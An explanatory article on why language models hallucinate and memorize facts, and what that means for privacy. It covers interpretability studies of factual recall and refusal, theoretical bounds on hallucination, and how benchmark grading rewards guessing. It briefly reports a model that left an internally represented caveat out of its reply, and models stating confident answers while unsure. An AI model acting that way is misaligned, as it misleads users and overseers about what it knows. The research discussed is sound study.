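# Hallucination and memorization inside language models, and what they mean for privacy

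## How a language model stores and recalls facts

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to continue a passage, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The model learns facts during training and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These facts can include the boiling point of water, the owner of a company or the address of a private person, and no index shows which weights hold a given fact. Storing information this way has two side effects that concern privacy. Models sometimes make factual claims that nothing in their training supports, and they sometimes repeat training text word for word.

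Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the phone number of a dentist in a small town. The model might output the real number, which appeared on a web page in its training text, or, if the number never appeared there, an invented one with the right length, area code and spacing. It produces both by picking likely next pieces of text, and nothing in the reply shows where the digits came from. A confident tone doesn't indicate that the number is real, because the same wording surrounds phone numbers everywhere. Only an outside check, such as dialling, can show whether the number is correct, and an invented number may belong to somebody with no connection to the dentist.

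The invented number is a *hallucination*, a fluent statement of fact that is false or has no support in the model's training data or its prompt (the text the user supplies). The real number is a product of *memorization*, which means that the model's weights hold information specific to particular training examples, beyond what general patterns would predict. A model can get the dentist's area code right from the name of the town alone, so only the remaining digits, if correct, are evidence that it memorized anything about the dentist.

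Papers also use "hallucination" and "memorization" in other ways. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, whatever its origin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 separately measures "input hallucination", which covers misreporting a file, a tool's output or an earlier message from the user. "Memorization" is used even more loosely. The survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, includes work on exact repetition, on passages that a model pieces together from many near-duplicates, and on the learning of facts in general. Two papers can therefore report very different amounts of memorization for the same behavior in the same model.

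### From text to prediction

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two small, well-studied open models, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens each. Common words usually have their own token, but rarer names are split into pieces. The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, for example, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Most private people have names that are split this way, so a model has to combine fragments that also occur in many other names before it can retrieve anything about them.

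During training, the model receives a passage and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have had a higher probability, and the process repeats across the whole collection. This procedure does not distinguish what is true from what is frequent. The model predicts better if it learns that phone numbers in a region start with the same three digits, and also if it stores one particular number that appears on many pages, and training does both. Ordinary training also does not limit how far a single document can move the weights, whereas training with differential privacy does. Developers later train the model to behave as an assistant, but most of its facts come from the first stage.

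Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 of them and GPT-J has 28. At each token position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe an update that, in simplified symbols, is

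$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at a given position after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the contribution of that layer's attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the contribution of its MLP layer (the initials stand for multilayer perceptron). Since every layer adds to the vector and none replaces it, the vector works as a running total. Researchers call it the *residual stream*.

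Attention heads are the only parts of the network that move information from one position to another. A head scores every position up to the current one for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted blend of information from those positions to the current position's vector. Later positions receive a score of minus infinity, which becomes a weight of zero, so information only flows forwards through the text.

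An MLP layer works on one position at a time:

$$m_\ell = W_F\,\sigma\big(W_I(h_{\ell-1}+a_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $W_I$ compares the incoming vector with thousands of learned patterns. The function $\sigma$ passes on the strong matches and weakens most of the others, and the matrix $W_F$ adds a corresponding learned vector for each match. Each pattern and its corresponding vector make up one neuron. One can think of this as a lookup table that accepts approximate matches. If the incoming vector resembles the name of a company, the layer adds information that the training text associates with that company.

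After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Some token therefore always has the highest probability, whether or not the training text contained the fact in question. The model outputs "I don't know" only when those words are a likely continuation, and in some models, internal features that respond to familiar names affect how likely they are.

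### Three steps from a name to a fact

Geva and colleagues traced how language models recall facts, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They call "Beats Music" the subject, "is owned by" the relation and "Apple" the attribute. They sampled their prompts from a public set, choosing 1,209 that GPT-2 completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly.

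Recall begins at the last token of the subject, here "Music", where the early layers add information about the company to the vector. To see this, Geva and colleagues took the vector from an intermediate layer and decoded it into words as though it were the final one. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), covers this technique under its usual name, the logit lens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top-scoring words include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For the American footballer Joe Montana in GPT-J, they include "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Geva and colleagues also checked the fifty top-scoring tokens for each subject against Wikipedia paragraphs about it. In the upper-middle layers, close to half of the fifty appeared in those paragraphs. The share was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J when they instead used the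 average of the subject's token vectors before any layer had processed them.

The enrichment comes mainly from the MLP layers. When the researchers set the output of GPT-2's early MLP layers at that position to zero, ten consecutive layers at a time, the share of related words fell by about 88% on average. Doing the same to the attention heads lowered it by less than 30%.

In the Beats Music sentence, the name comes before the question, and attention reaches only backwards. The vector at "Music" therefore cannot depend on the question, and the model gathers a set of associations with the name whatever the prompt asks. If the same holds for people, a prompt that mentions someone in passing will cause the model to retrieve much of what it associates with them, including details that no user requested and that never reach the output. The experiments used subjects with Wikipedia coverage, so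 extending this to obscure people is an extrapolation.

The relation then has to reach the last token of the prompt ("by"), where the model makes its prediction. To test this, the researchers blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered it by 35% to 45%. This effect was greatest in earlier layers than the effect of blocking attention to the subject, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

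In the middle-to-upper layers, attention heads at the last position read from the enriched vector at "Music" and write "Apple" into the running total. Geva and colleagues call this operation attribute extraction. It is part of the model's ordinary recall and is unrelated to extraction in the privacy sense, which means recovering training data from a model. Cutting the links to the subject in these layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of the attention heads in at least one layer had the model's final answer as its top word. For the MLP layers, the figure was 31.3%.

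Besides copying information, the heads raise the right answer's rank. At read-out, the answer ranked about thousandth, on average, among the words in the subject's vector, and the heads moved it to first. Some heads also store facts in their own weights. For 30.2% of the read-outs in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights map the subject's tokens directly to the answer, and in GPT-2 these mappings were spread over 150 heads. The read-out also depends on the earlier enrichment. When the researchers gave the heads a less processed version of the subject's vector, from an earlier layer, the rate of successful read-outs fell by as much as half.

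Recalling a single fact depends on both MLP layers low in the network and attention heads high in it, in proportions that vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT-style models but found that in the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, facts are concentrated more in attention than in the MLP layers. There is no good reason to assume that the leading models of 2026 follow GPT-2 in detail. Even in GPT-2, the three-step account does not cover every correct answer, since roughly three in ten prompts showed no read-out by attention heads.

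The study has two further gaps that matter for privacy. The sample contained only correct answers, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model gets a fact wrong. The researchers also followed the prediction of only one token, which was sometimes just the first fragment of the answer ("Wash" for "Washington"). A phone number spans several tokens, and each prediction after the first can also draw on the preceding digits.

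### What the research tools can establish

A signal inside a model may predict the model's output without helping to produce it. Evidence of prediction is much easier to get than evidence of cause, and people can easily mistake the first for the second.

A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum and a threshold, that researchers train to make predictions from a model's internal vectors. They might record the residual stream at the last token of several thousand questions, label each question by whether the model went on to answer it correctly, train the probe on most of them, and test it on the rest. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score on new questions shows that the vector contains easily readable information about correctness, but not that the network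 uses it.

A probe might predict, with an AUROC of 0.85, whether a model will get people's phone numbers right. But it may only be detecting how famous each person is, because famous people's details appear on more pages and the model learns them better. If so, removing the information about fame from the vector might not change the digits the model produces. This would not matter to a developer who wants to put a warning on doubtful answers, since that requires only a reliable prediction. But deleting somebody's address requires finding the parts of the network that produce it, and a probe cannot identify them.

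In a causal intervention, researchers change something inside the network, run the prompt again and compare the outputs. They can set a component's output to zero, cut an attention link as Geva and colleagues did, copy in a vector from a run on a different prompt, or add a chosen direction to the residual stream. If the output changes, the altered part affected that output on that prompt.

Interventions can still mislead. Zeroing a component can put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, making the answer fail for reasons unrelated to the fact. An unchanged output doesn't show that the component is normally uninvolved, because another component may have taken over. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that blocking a link at one layer does not stop information that has already crossed at a lower layer, so they blocked several layers together.

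A harder problem for erasing facts is that knowing where a fact matters during recall does not yet tell us which weights to edit. Geva and colleagues cite 2023 work by Peter Hase and others, who showed that editing weights outside the places where localization methods locate a fact can still change it.

Probes and interventions both need a target, and individual neurons make poor ones because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

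$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_k f_k(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_k$ is a direction in the model's vector space, and $f_k(\mathbf{x})$ gives its strength, which is zero for most entries at any moment. Researchers call a direction a feature when it matches a recognisable concept. They identify the concept by collecting the passages that activate the direction most strongly, so a direction that is most active on strings of digits after the word "call" might get the label "phone number". The label is a guess from examples, made by a person or another model, and it can be too broad or wrong. The sum also never reproduces the vector exactly, so the dictionary misses some of what the model computes. Like the probe, a feature that is active whenever a model recites a phone number predicts the recitation, but researchers have to intervene on the feature to learn whether it contributes.

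An *attribution graph* shows how features lead, step by step, to a model's output on one prompt. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a substitute that works through readable features, then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output token. For the Beats Music prompt, the graph might run from a feature for the company, through one for ownership, to the word "Apple". Anthropic's researchers have drawn such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The arrows between features describe the substitute, which only approximates the original model, and they hold for only one prompt. Researchers therefore test the important arrows by intervening on the real model, and those that pass deserve much more trust.

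Developers can also apply newer tools to their own closed models. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns an internal vector into a sentence describing it. A Claude-based investigator then looked for places where these descriptions differed from what an early version of Mythos 5.1 had written. One pattern it found was that the model represented an important caveat internally but left it out of its reply. The descriptions are generated text, so they can be fluent but wrong. Human reviewers went through the behaviours the investigator flagged.

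### How often leading models hallucinate

The best models of late 2026 still get a noticeable share of factual questions wrong when they have to answer from their weights alone. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and lets a model decline without penalty. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three of the models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). On Artificial Analysis' December 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers correct and a net score, correct minus wrong, of 67. That implies it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it failed to get right. The results from the two dates are not strictly comparable, because the test has since dropped questions that had become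 too easy. The leaderboard also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, which a model can keep low by declining often. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters going by its name, is third at 8%. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score on the public questions was 0.57, level with Mythos 5 within the margin of error. In July 2026 Anthropic had also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while it was in fact unsure. Less evidence has been published about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained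 that the model's system card omits even the number of questions in the company's internal hallucination test.

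## Why models give confident false answers about rare facts

A model can judge that 17 is smaller than 252,395 even if that comparison never appeared in its training text, because the answer follows from a general rule. A birthday or the last four digits of a phone number can't be derived from a rule, so a model that has not seen one can only guess it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) call such facts arbitrary in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

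Such guesses look just like answers the model knows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for lead author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Two theories explain errors like this. A statistical one covers people whose birthdays were missing from the training text. A newer one, from information theory, covers facts that were in the text but that the model has too little memory to store exactly.

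### Counting the facts that appear once

Suppose the training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give a senator's, and two private individuals have one each. Each of those two people is a *singleton*, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of statements, here 20%:

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{|S|}{N}$$

Kalai and colleagues define $S$ as the set of questions answered exactly once in the training data, not counting "I don't know" as an answer, and $N$ as the number of training examples.

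The rate estimates how much the training text is missing. If we remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a two in ten chance that it is a singleton, meaning that none of the other nine mentions the same person. An eleventh statement from the same source should therefore be about someone new about 20% of the time. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

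In ordinary text, a sentence that starts to state someone's birthday usually goes on to give a date. A *base model*, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, does the same even for people who don't appear in its training data. If it predicts well, it states birthdays about as often as ordinary text does. Nothing in its training data indicates which date is right for these people, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

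This reasoning requires the model to be calibrated, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and colleagues use a weak version of this requirement. They take all the responses whose probability under the model is above a certain threshold, and compare the total probability the model gives them with their total probability in the training distribution. The difference is $\delta$. Ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because whenever the two totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would lower its training loss. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

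With probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a model trained on $N$ examples then satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. Suppose the training text has 100 million birthday statements and a singleton rate of 20%. The third term is then about 1.5 points, and a perfectly calibrated model must give a false date at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements the third term grows to nearly 12 points and the guarantee drops to about 8%, so the bound means most for very large collections. It is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues show that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20% in the 100-million case.

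The proof turns generation into a yes-or-no test. Any model can classify statements by accepting those to which it gives more than the threshold probability. The model's error rate when generating is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. If nothing distinguishes true dates from false ones, the classifier is wrong half the time, so nearly all the dates the model generates are wrong.

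The bound uses singletons only to measure how many people never appeared in the training data. A model could recite every once-seen birthday correctly and still satisfy the bound, because its errors would be about the people who never appeared.

### How far the bound reaches

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask questions with the same frequencies as that text. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is drawn at random, independently of the other answers. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail, since real text contains mistakes and users ask unusual things. Kalai and Vempala were less sure about their original version, which had no questions and allowed only one fact per document. They conceded that the minimum might be lower for real text, where, for example,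 several facts can appear together.

In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data and found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with it. When they deliberately broke calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the collection, the hallucination rate halved in some cases. This would be a doubtful remedy for personal data, since giving extra weight to a private fact has much the same effect as training on it more often.

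Miscalibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that truths are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but dropped the assumption that the model is calibrated. They proved that any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will, with high probability, put some on false ones. Adding training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model still makes new statements.

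The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is the easiest to challenge. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a model that cannot rank unseen statements could find new truths only by luck. They trained models from two open families on materials science and genomics data with controlled shares of once-seen facts, then tested them on results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on a larger share of once-seen facts gave more correct new answers. In their revised theory, some unseen statements are plausible candidates, and a model that draws on them makes errors in proportion to its discoveries. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model will make, on average, one false statement for every discovery.

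This objection is strong for chemistry but weaker for birthdays, because no amount of other training data makes 15 June a better guess than 16 June for a stranger's birthday. Many personal details fall in between. A surname, for example, is a clue to a person's likely first language, so the bound applies best to whatever remains uncertain after a model has used such clues.

### Why grading keeps the guesses coming

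The bound applies to base models, and developers could in principle train them afterwards to stop guessing. Kalai and colleagues attribute the continued guessing largely to how the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it scores 1/365 of a point on average by guessing a date and zero by declining. Guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

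A review of ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a scoring rubric that may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. The version of this argument published in Nature is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

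Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a target of 90% a mistake costs 9 points, and naming a random birthday loses about 9 points on average.

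The net score in AA-Omniscience in effect sets the confidence target at 50%, so a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The choice of score can change which model appears to have improved. Plain accuracy would favour Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5, although their net scores were level. Scoring by accuracy alone certainly rewards guessing, but it is harder to say how much of today's hallucination this explains. Developers also train models for their own goals, and outsiders don't know how much weight they give to public benchmark scores.

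### What it costs to store a fact

A shortage of examples cannot explain every false answer. Most published articles and books appear on several web pages, in reference lists, catalogues and authors' CVs, so few appear only once in the training data, yet models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suspected that the cause was limited capacity, because a model has to store so many other things in the same weights. Guo and Li (2026) formalized this suspicion as a theorem in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*.

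Guo and Li treat recall as a membership test. They start with a list of every plausible claim of some kind, such as every possible phone number for every dentist, of which a tiny fraction are true. Training stores information about the true ones. The model then receives a claim from the list and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the stored set. Bloom filters in software perform a similar test. They are compact summaries of a list that recognise every member but also accept some non-members. Guo and Li make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the training data are perfect and that any claim outside the stored set is false, so the model has no unseen truths to guess at. Given enough memory, it would make no mistakes.

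Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of the scores that the model gives to facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution for non-facts. When facts are very rare among plausible claims, the smallest possible memory, in bits per fact, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

This quantity measures how sharply the scores separate facts from non-facts. It is zero for a model that gives everything the same score, and such a model needs no memory.

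Consider a model that accepts every fact, with a score of 1, and also accepts a fraction $e$ of the non-facts. All of $\mu_K$ sits at the score 1, where $\mu_N$ has probability $e$, so the sum has a single term:

$$1\cdot\log_2\frac{1}{e} = \log_2\frac{1}{e}$$

We can also derive the same figure from an endless numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts a fraction $e$ of all claims. The chance that a given rule accepts all $n$ facts is $e^n$, so finding one that does takes about $(1/e)^n$ tries. Writing down that rule's number takes $n\log_2(1/e)$ bits, or $\log_2(1/e)$ bits per fact.

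For a dentist's phone number whose last four digits follow no pattern, there are 10,000 possible values:

| False claims accepted | Bits per fact | False values accepted, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 6.6 | about 100 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | about 10 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | about 1 |

The 1% row is equivalent to storing only the first two of the four digits, which carry 6.6 bits and leave 100 numbers that fit. Reducing the expected number of false matches to one takes 13.3 bits, as much as all four digits carry. Each halving of the false acceptances requires another bit per fact. If the number of possible claims is unlimited, no finite memory can eliminate false acceptances unless the model rejects everything.

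Guo and Li analyze models with too little memory, trained with log loss, the standard measure of error, which punishes confident mistakes severely. They prove that the only optimal use of the memory is to give all facts one high score, some non-facts exactly the same score, and the remaining non-facts zero, rather than to give doubtful claims a middling score. A filter based on the score therefore cannot remove any of the high-scoring false claims without removing every fact as well.

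### Tests on random strings and book numbers

To test this, Guo and Li trained very small transformers, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, to accept 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as true and reject all others as false. In the middle-sized model, which had one parameter per true string, a noticeable share of the false strings received the same high scores as the true ones. The measured divergence was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors the model made. When they weighted training more heavily towards accepting true strings, the model missed fewer of them but accepted many more false ones.

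They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion parameters, on 10,000 facts at a time, training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights frozen. Some runs used random 13-digit numbers and others used real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had genuine prefixes and valid check digits, so they looked right. All twelve runs came out 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not measurably improve the final trade-off, even for ISBNs, which have some structure.

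These experiments support the theorem's account of the errors, but in an artificial task. The models learned from labelled false examples and returned a score, whereas a chatbot learns mostly from text to imitate and has to produce the phone number itself. The theorem also doesn't specify how much memory a large model devotes to phone numbers. The total memory is large, at around two bits per parameter by researchers' measurements, but Guo and Li argue that grammar and general knowledge take up most of it because they reduce the training loss more. They cite experiments on invented profiles in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in its training data. Without a figure for the remaining memory, nobody can use the theorem to predict a leading model's hallucination rate.

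### Whether declining to answer solves the problem

On the statistical account, a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. A program that looks up questions in a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" never hallucinates, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point and adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. The low hallucination rate of LFM3-1.7B suggests that a model doesn't need to be large to decline.

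The database, however, has an exact record of what it contains. To decline at the right moments, a neural network must distinguish the birthdays it has stored from those it has not, which is the membership test again. On Guo and Li's account, declining therefore only exchanges one error for another. A model with 6.6 bits per fact can accept all true phone numbers and 1% of the false ones. By the same theorem, it could instead reject half of the true numbers and accept only about one false number in 40,000. That may suit a product that handles personal details, but the model would refuse many questions it could have answered. Raising the confidence threshold on a model that is optimal for log loss would not achieve this, since its true and false answers share one score. The developer would have to train the model to make fewer false acceptances.

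With retrieval, a model can look facts up in an outside source, so its limited memory matters less. Guo and Li give this as the reason retrieval reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues agree that retrieval helps, but note that when a search finds nothing, a benchmark that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing.

The two theories are compatible, and a single wrong answer rarely shows which one applies. DeepSeek-V3's training data may not have included Kalai's birthday, or the model may have stored too little of it. The difference matters to Kalai because only in the second case could the weights contain part of the date.

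### Why accuracy on rare cases requires memorization

Storing more facts more exactly would reduce both kinds of error, but that is memorization. Vitaly Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner sometimes has to memorize. He studied classification, where a model learns to label examples. A model has memorized an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the full dataset, but would be unlikely to predict it if that example had been left out.

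Real datasets have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of case are very common and a great many are rare. For example, a program that learns to sort letters by language might be trained on a collection with only one letter labelled Faroese. That letter might be a mislabelled Danish one, or it might be the program's only guide to every Faroese letter it later receives. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorization, explains that the two possibilities are statistically indistinguishable during training. Memorizing a mislabelled letter does little harm, but if the program ignores a real Faroese one, it will get all later Faroese letters wrong. When rare kinds together make up a large share of future cases, a learner has to memorize its one-off examples, including some useless ones, to come close to the best achievable accuracy.

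Experiments on image classification supported the theory, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) states that it is unclear how well the theoretical results carry over to typical datasets.

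Memorizing a Faroese letter helps a model with other Faroese letters, but memorizing a dentist's phone number helps it only with questions about that dentist. Feldman's result about labels therefore gives no reason to think that a model must memorize private details to write or reason well. The narrower reason to memorize arbitrary facts is that a model answering from its weights alone can't reliably get them right unless it has stored them.

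Many of these facts are personal. Einstein's birthday appears on many pages, and large models seldom get it wrong. Another person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and Vempala mention public meeting notes as another place where unremarkable facts appear only once. Developers also remove duplicate pages before training, which leaves some repeated facts with a single appearance. A method that limits the influence of any single record, such as differential privacy, protects the person in the obituary by keeping the model from learning enough to state their birthday correctly, so it tends to reduce accuracy on rare cases first.

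## How a model decides whether to answer

Researchers have found internal signals in several models that could help the models decline questions they can't answer, but most of these signals track whether a name is familiar. A model can have seen a name thousands of times without storing the fact a user asks for, and it may then invent an answer.

### A refusal that is on by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account, using attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers entered "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant, the model continued with "Pickleball", the same kind of guess that base models make about strangers' birthdays. When they asked about his sport in a chat, Haiku replied that it could not find a record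 of a sports figure with that name.

The attribution graph for the start of this reply had two competing pathways. Features related to sport raised the probability of naming a sport. A group of features labelled "can't answer" raised the probability of an apology and had the larger effect. The "can't answer" features are active in passages where an assistant corrects a user's premise or says it lacks information.

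The "can't answer" features receive input directly from features that are active in almost any chat, so refusal is the default. They also receive input from "unknown name" features, which respond to the pieces of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names. The model therefore treats any name as unfamiliar unless something else in the network overrides this.

When Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan's sport, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The Jordan features also raise the probability of "Basketball" by a separate route. Because Haiku retrieves the answer and lifts the refusal along different pathways, the two pathways can give conflicting results.

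Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features in Haiku. When they strengthened the known-answer and known-entity features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the known-answer features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

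### When a familiar name lifts the refusal wrongly

The researchers also asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, Haiku declined to name a paper.

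None of the known-answer features was active for Batson. For Karpathy, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused this question too. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to lift the refusal even though the model had no correct title to give. Once a reply has begun as an answer, the model continues with something plausible, such as a famous deep-learning paper for a deep-learning researcher. Limited capacity, which Kalai and Vempala suspected as the cause of invented references, could explain why the model lacks the right title, while the mistaken activation of these features would explain why it offers a title anyway.

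This evidence covers a handful of prompts in one model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples from those successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model computes. The examples show that the misfire can happen, but not how many of Haiku's hallucinations begin this way.

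### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had already used many more names to find similar features in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the base model complete statements about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. These labels are imperfect because a model can guess an attribute of an unfamiliar film or know facts about it that the test left out.

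They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the residual stream at the last token of each name, and gave every feature a score:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f^{\text{known}}$ is the share of known entities on which the feature is active, and $f^{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown ones. A feature that is active on 80% of known films and 5% of unknown films would score 0.75 for films. Reversing the subtraction finds features that are active more often on unknown entities. To find features that work for all four types, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers.

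In the two-billion-parameter model, the top unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine". The top known-entity feature is active on the three real names. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ends, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often.

To see whether the features affect refusal, the researchers steered the chat version of the model, adding a multiple of a feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$ to the residual stream:

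$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

The value of $\alpha$ was about twice the length of the vector $\mathbf{x}$, a very large change. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction brought the refusal rate close to 100% for all four types of entity. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model give a birthday, 1 August 1994, for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream cut refusals sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

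The same directions also affect recall. In Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues found attribute-reading attention heads, like those Geva and colleagues described, that attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a known name lowered this attention, and adding the known-entity direction raised it. The network may therefore retrieve less about a name it represents as unknown, as well as being more likely to refuse.

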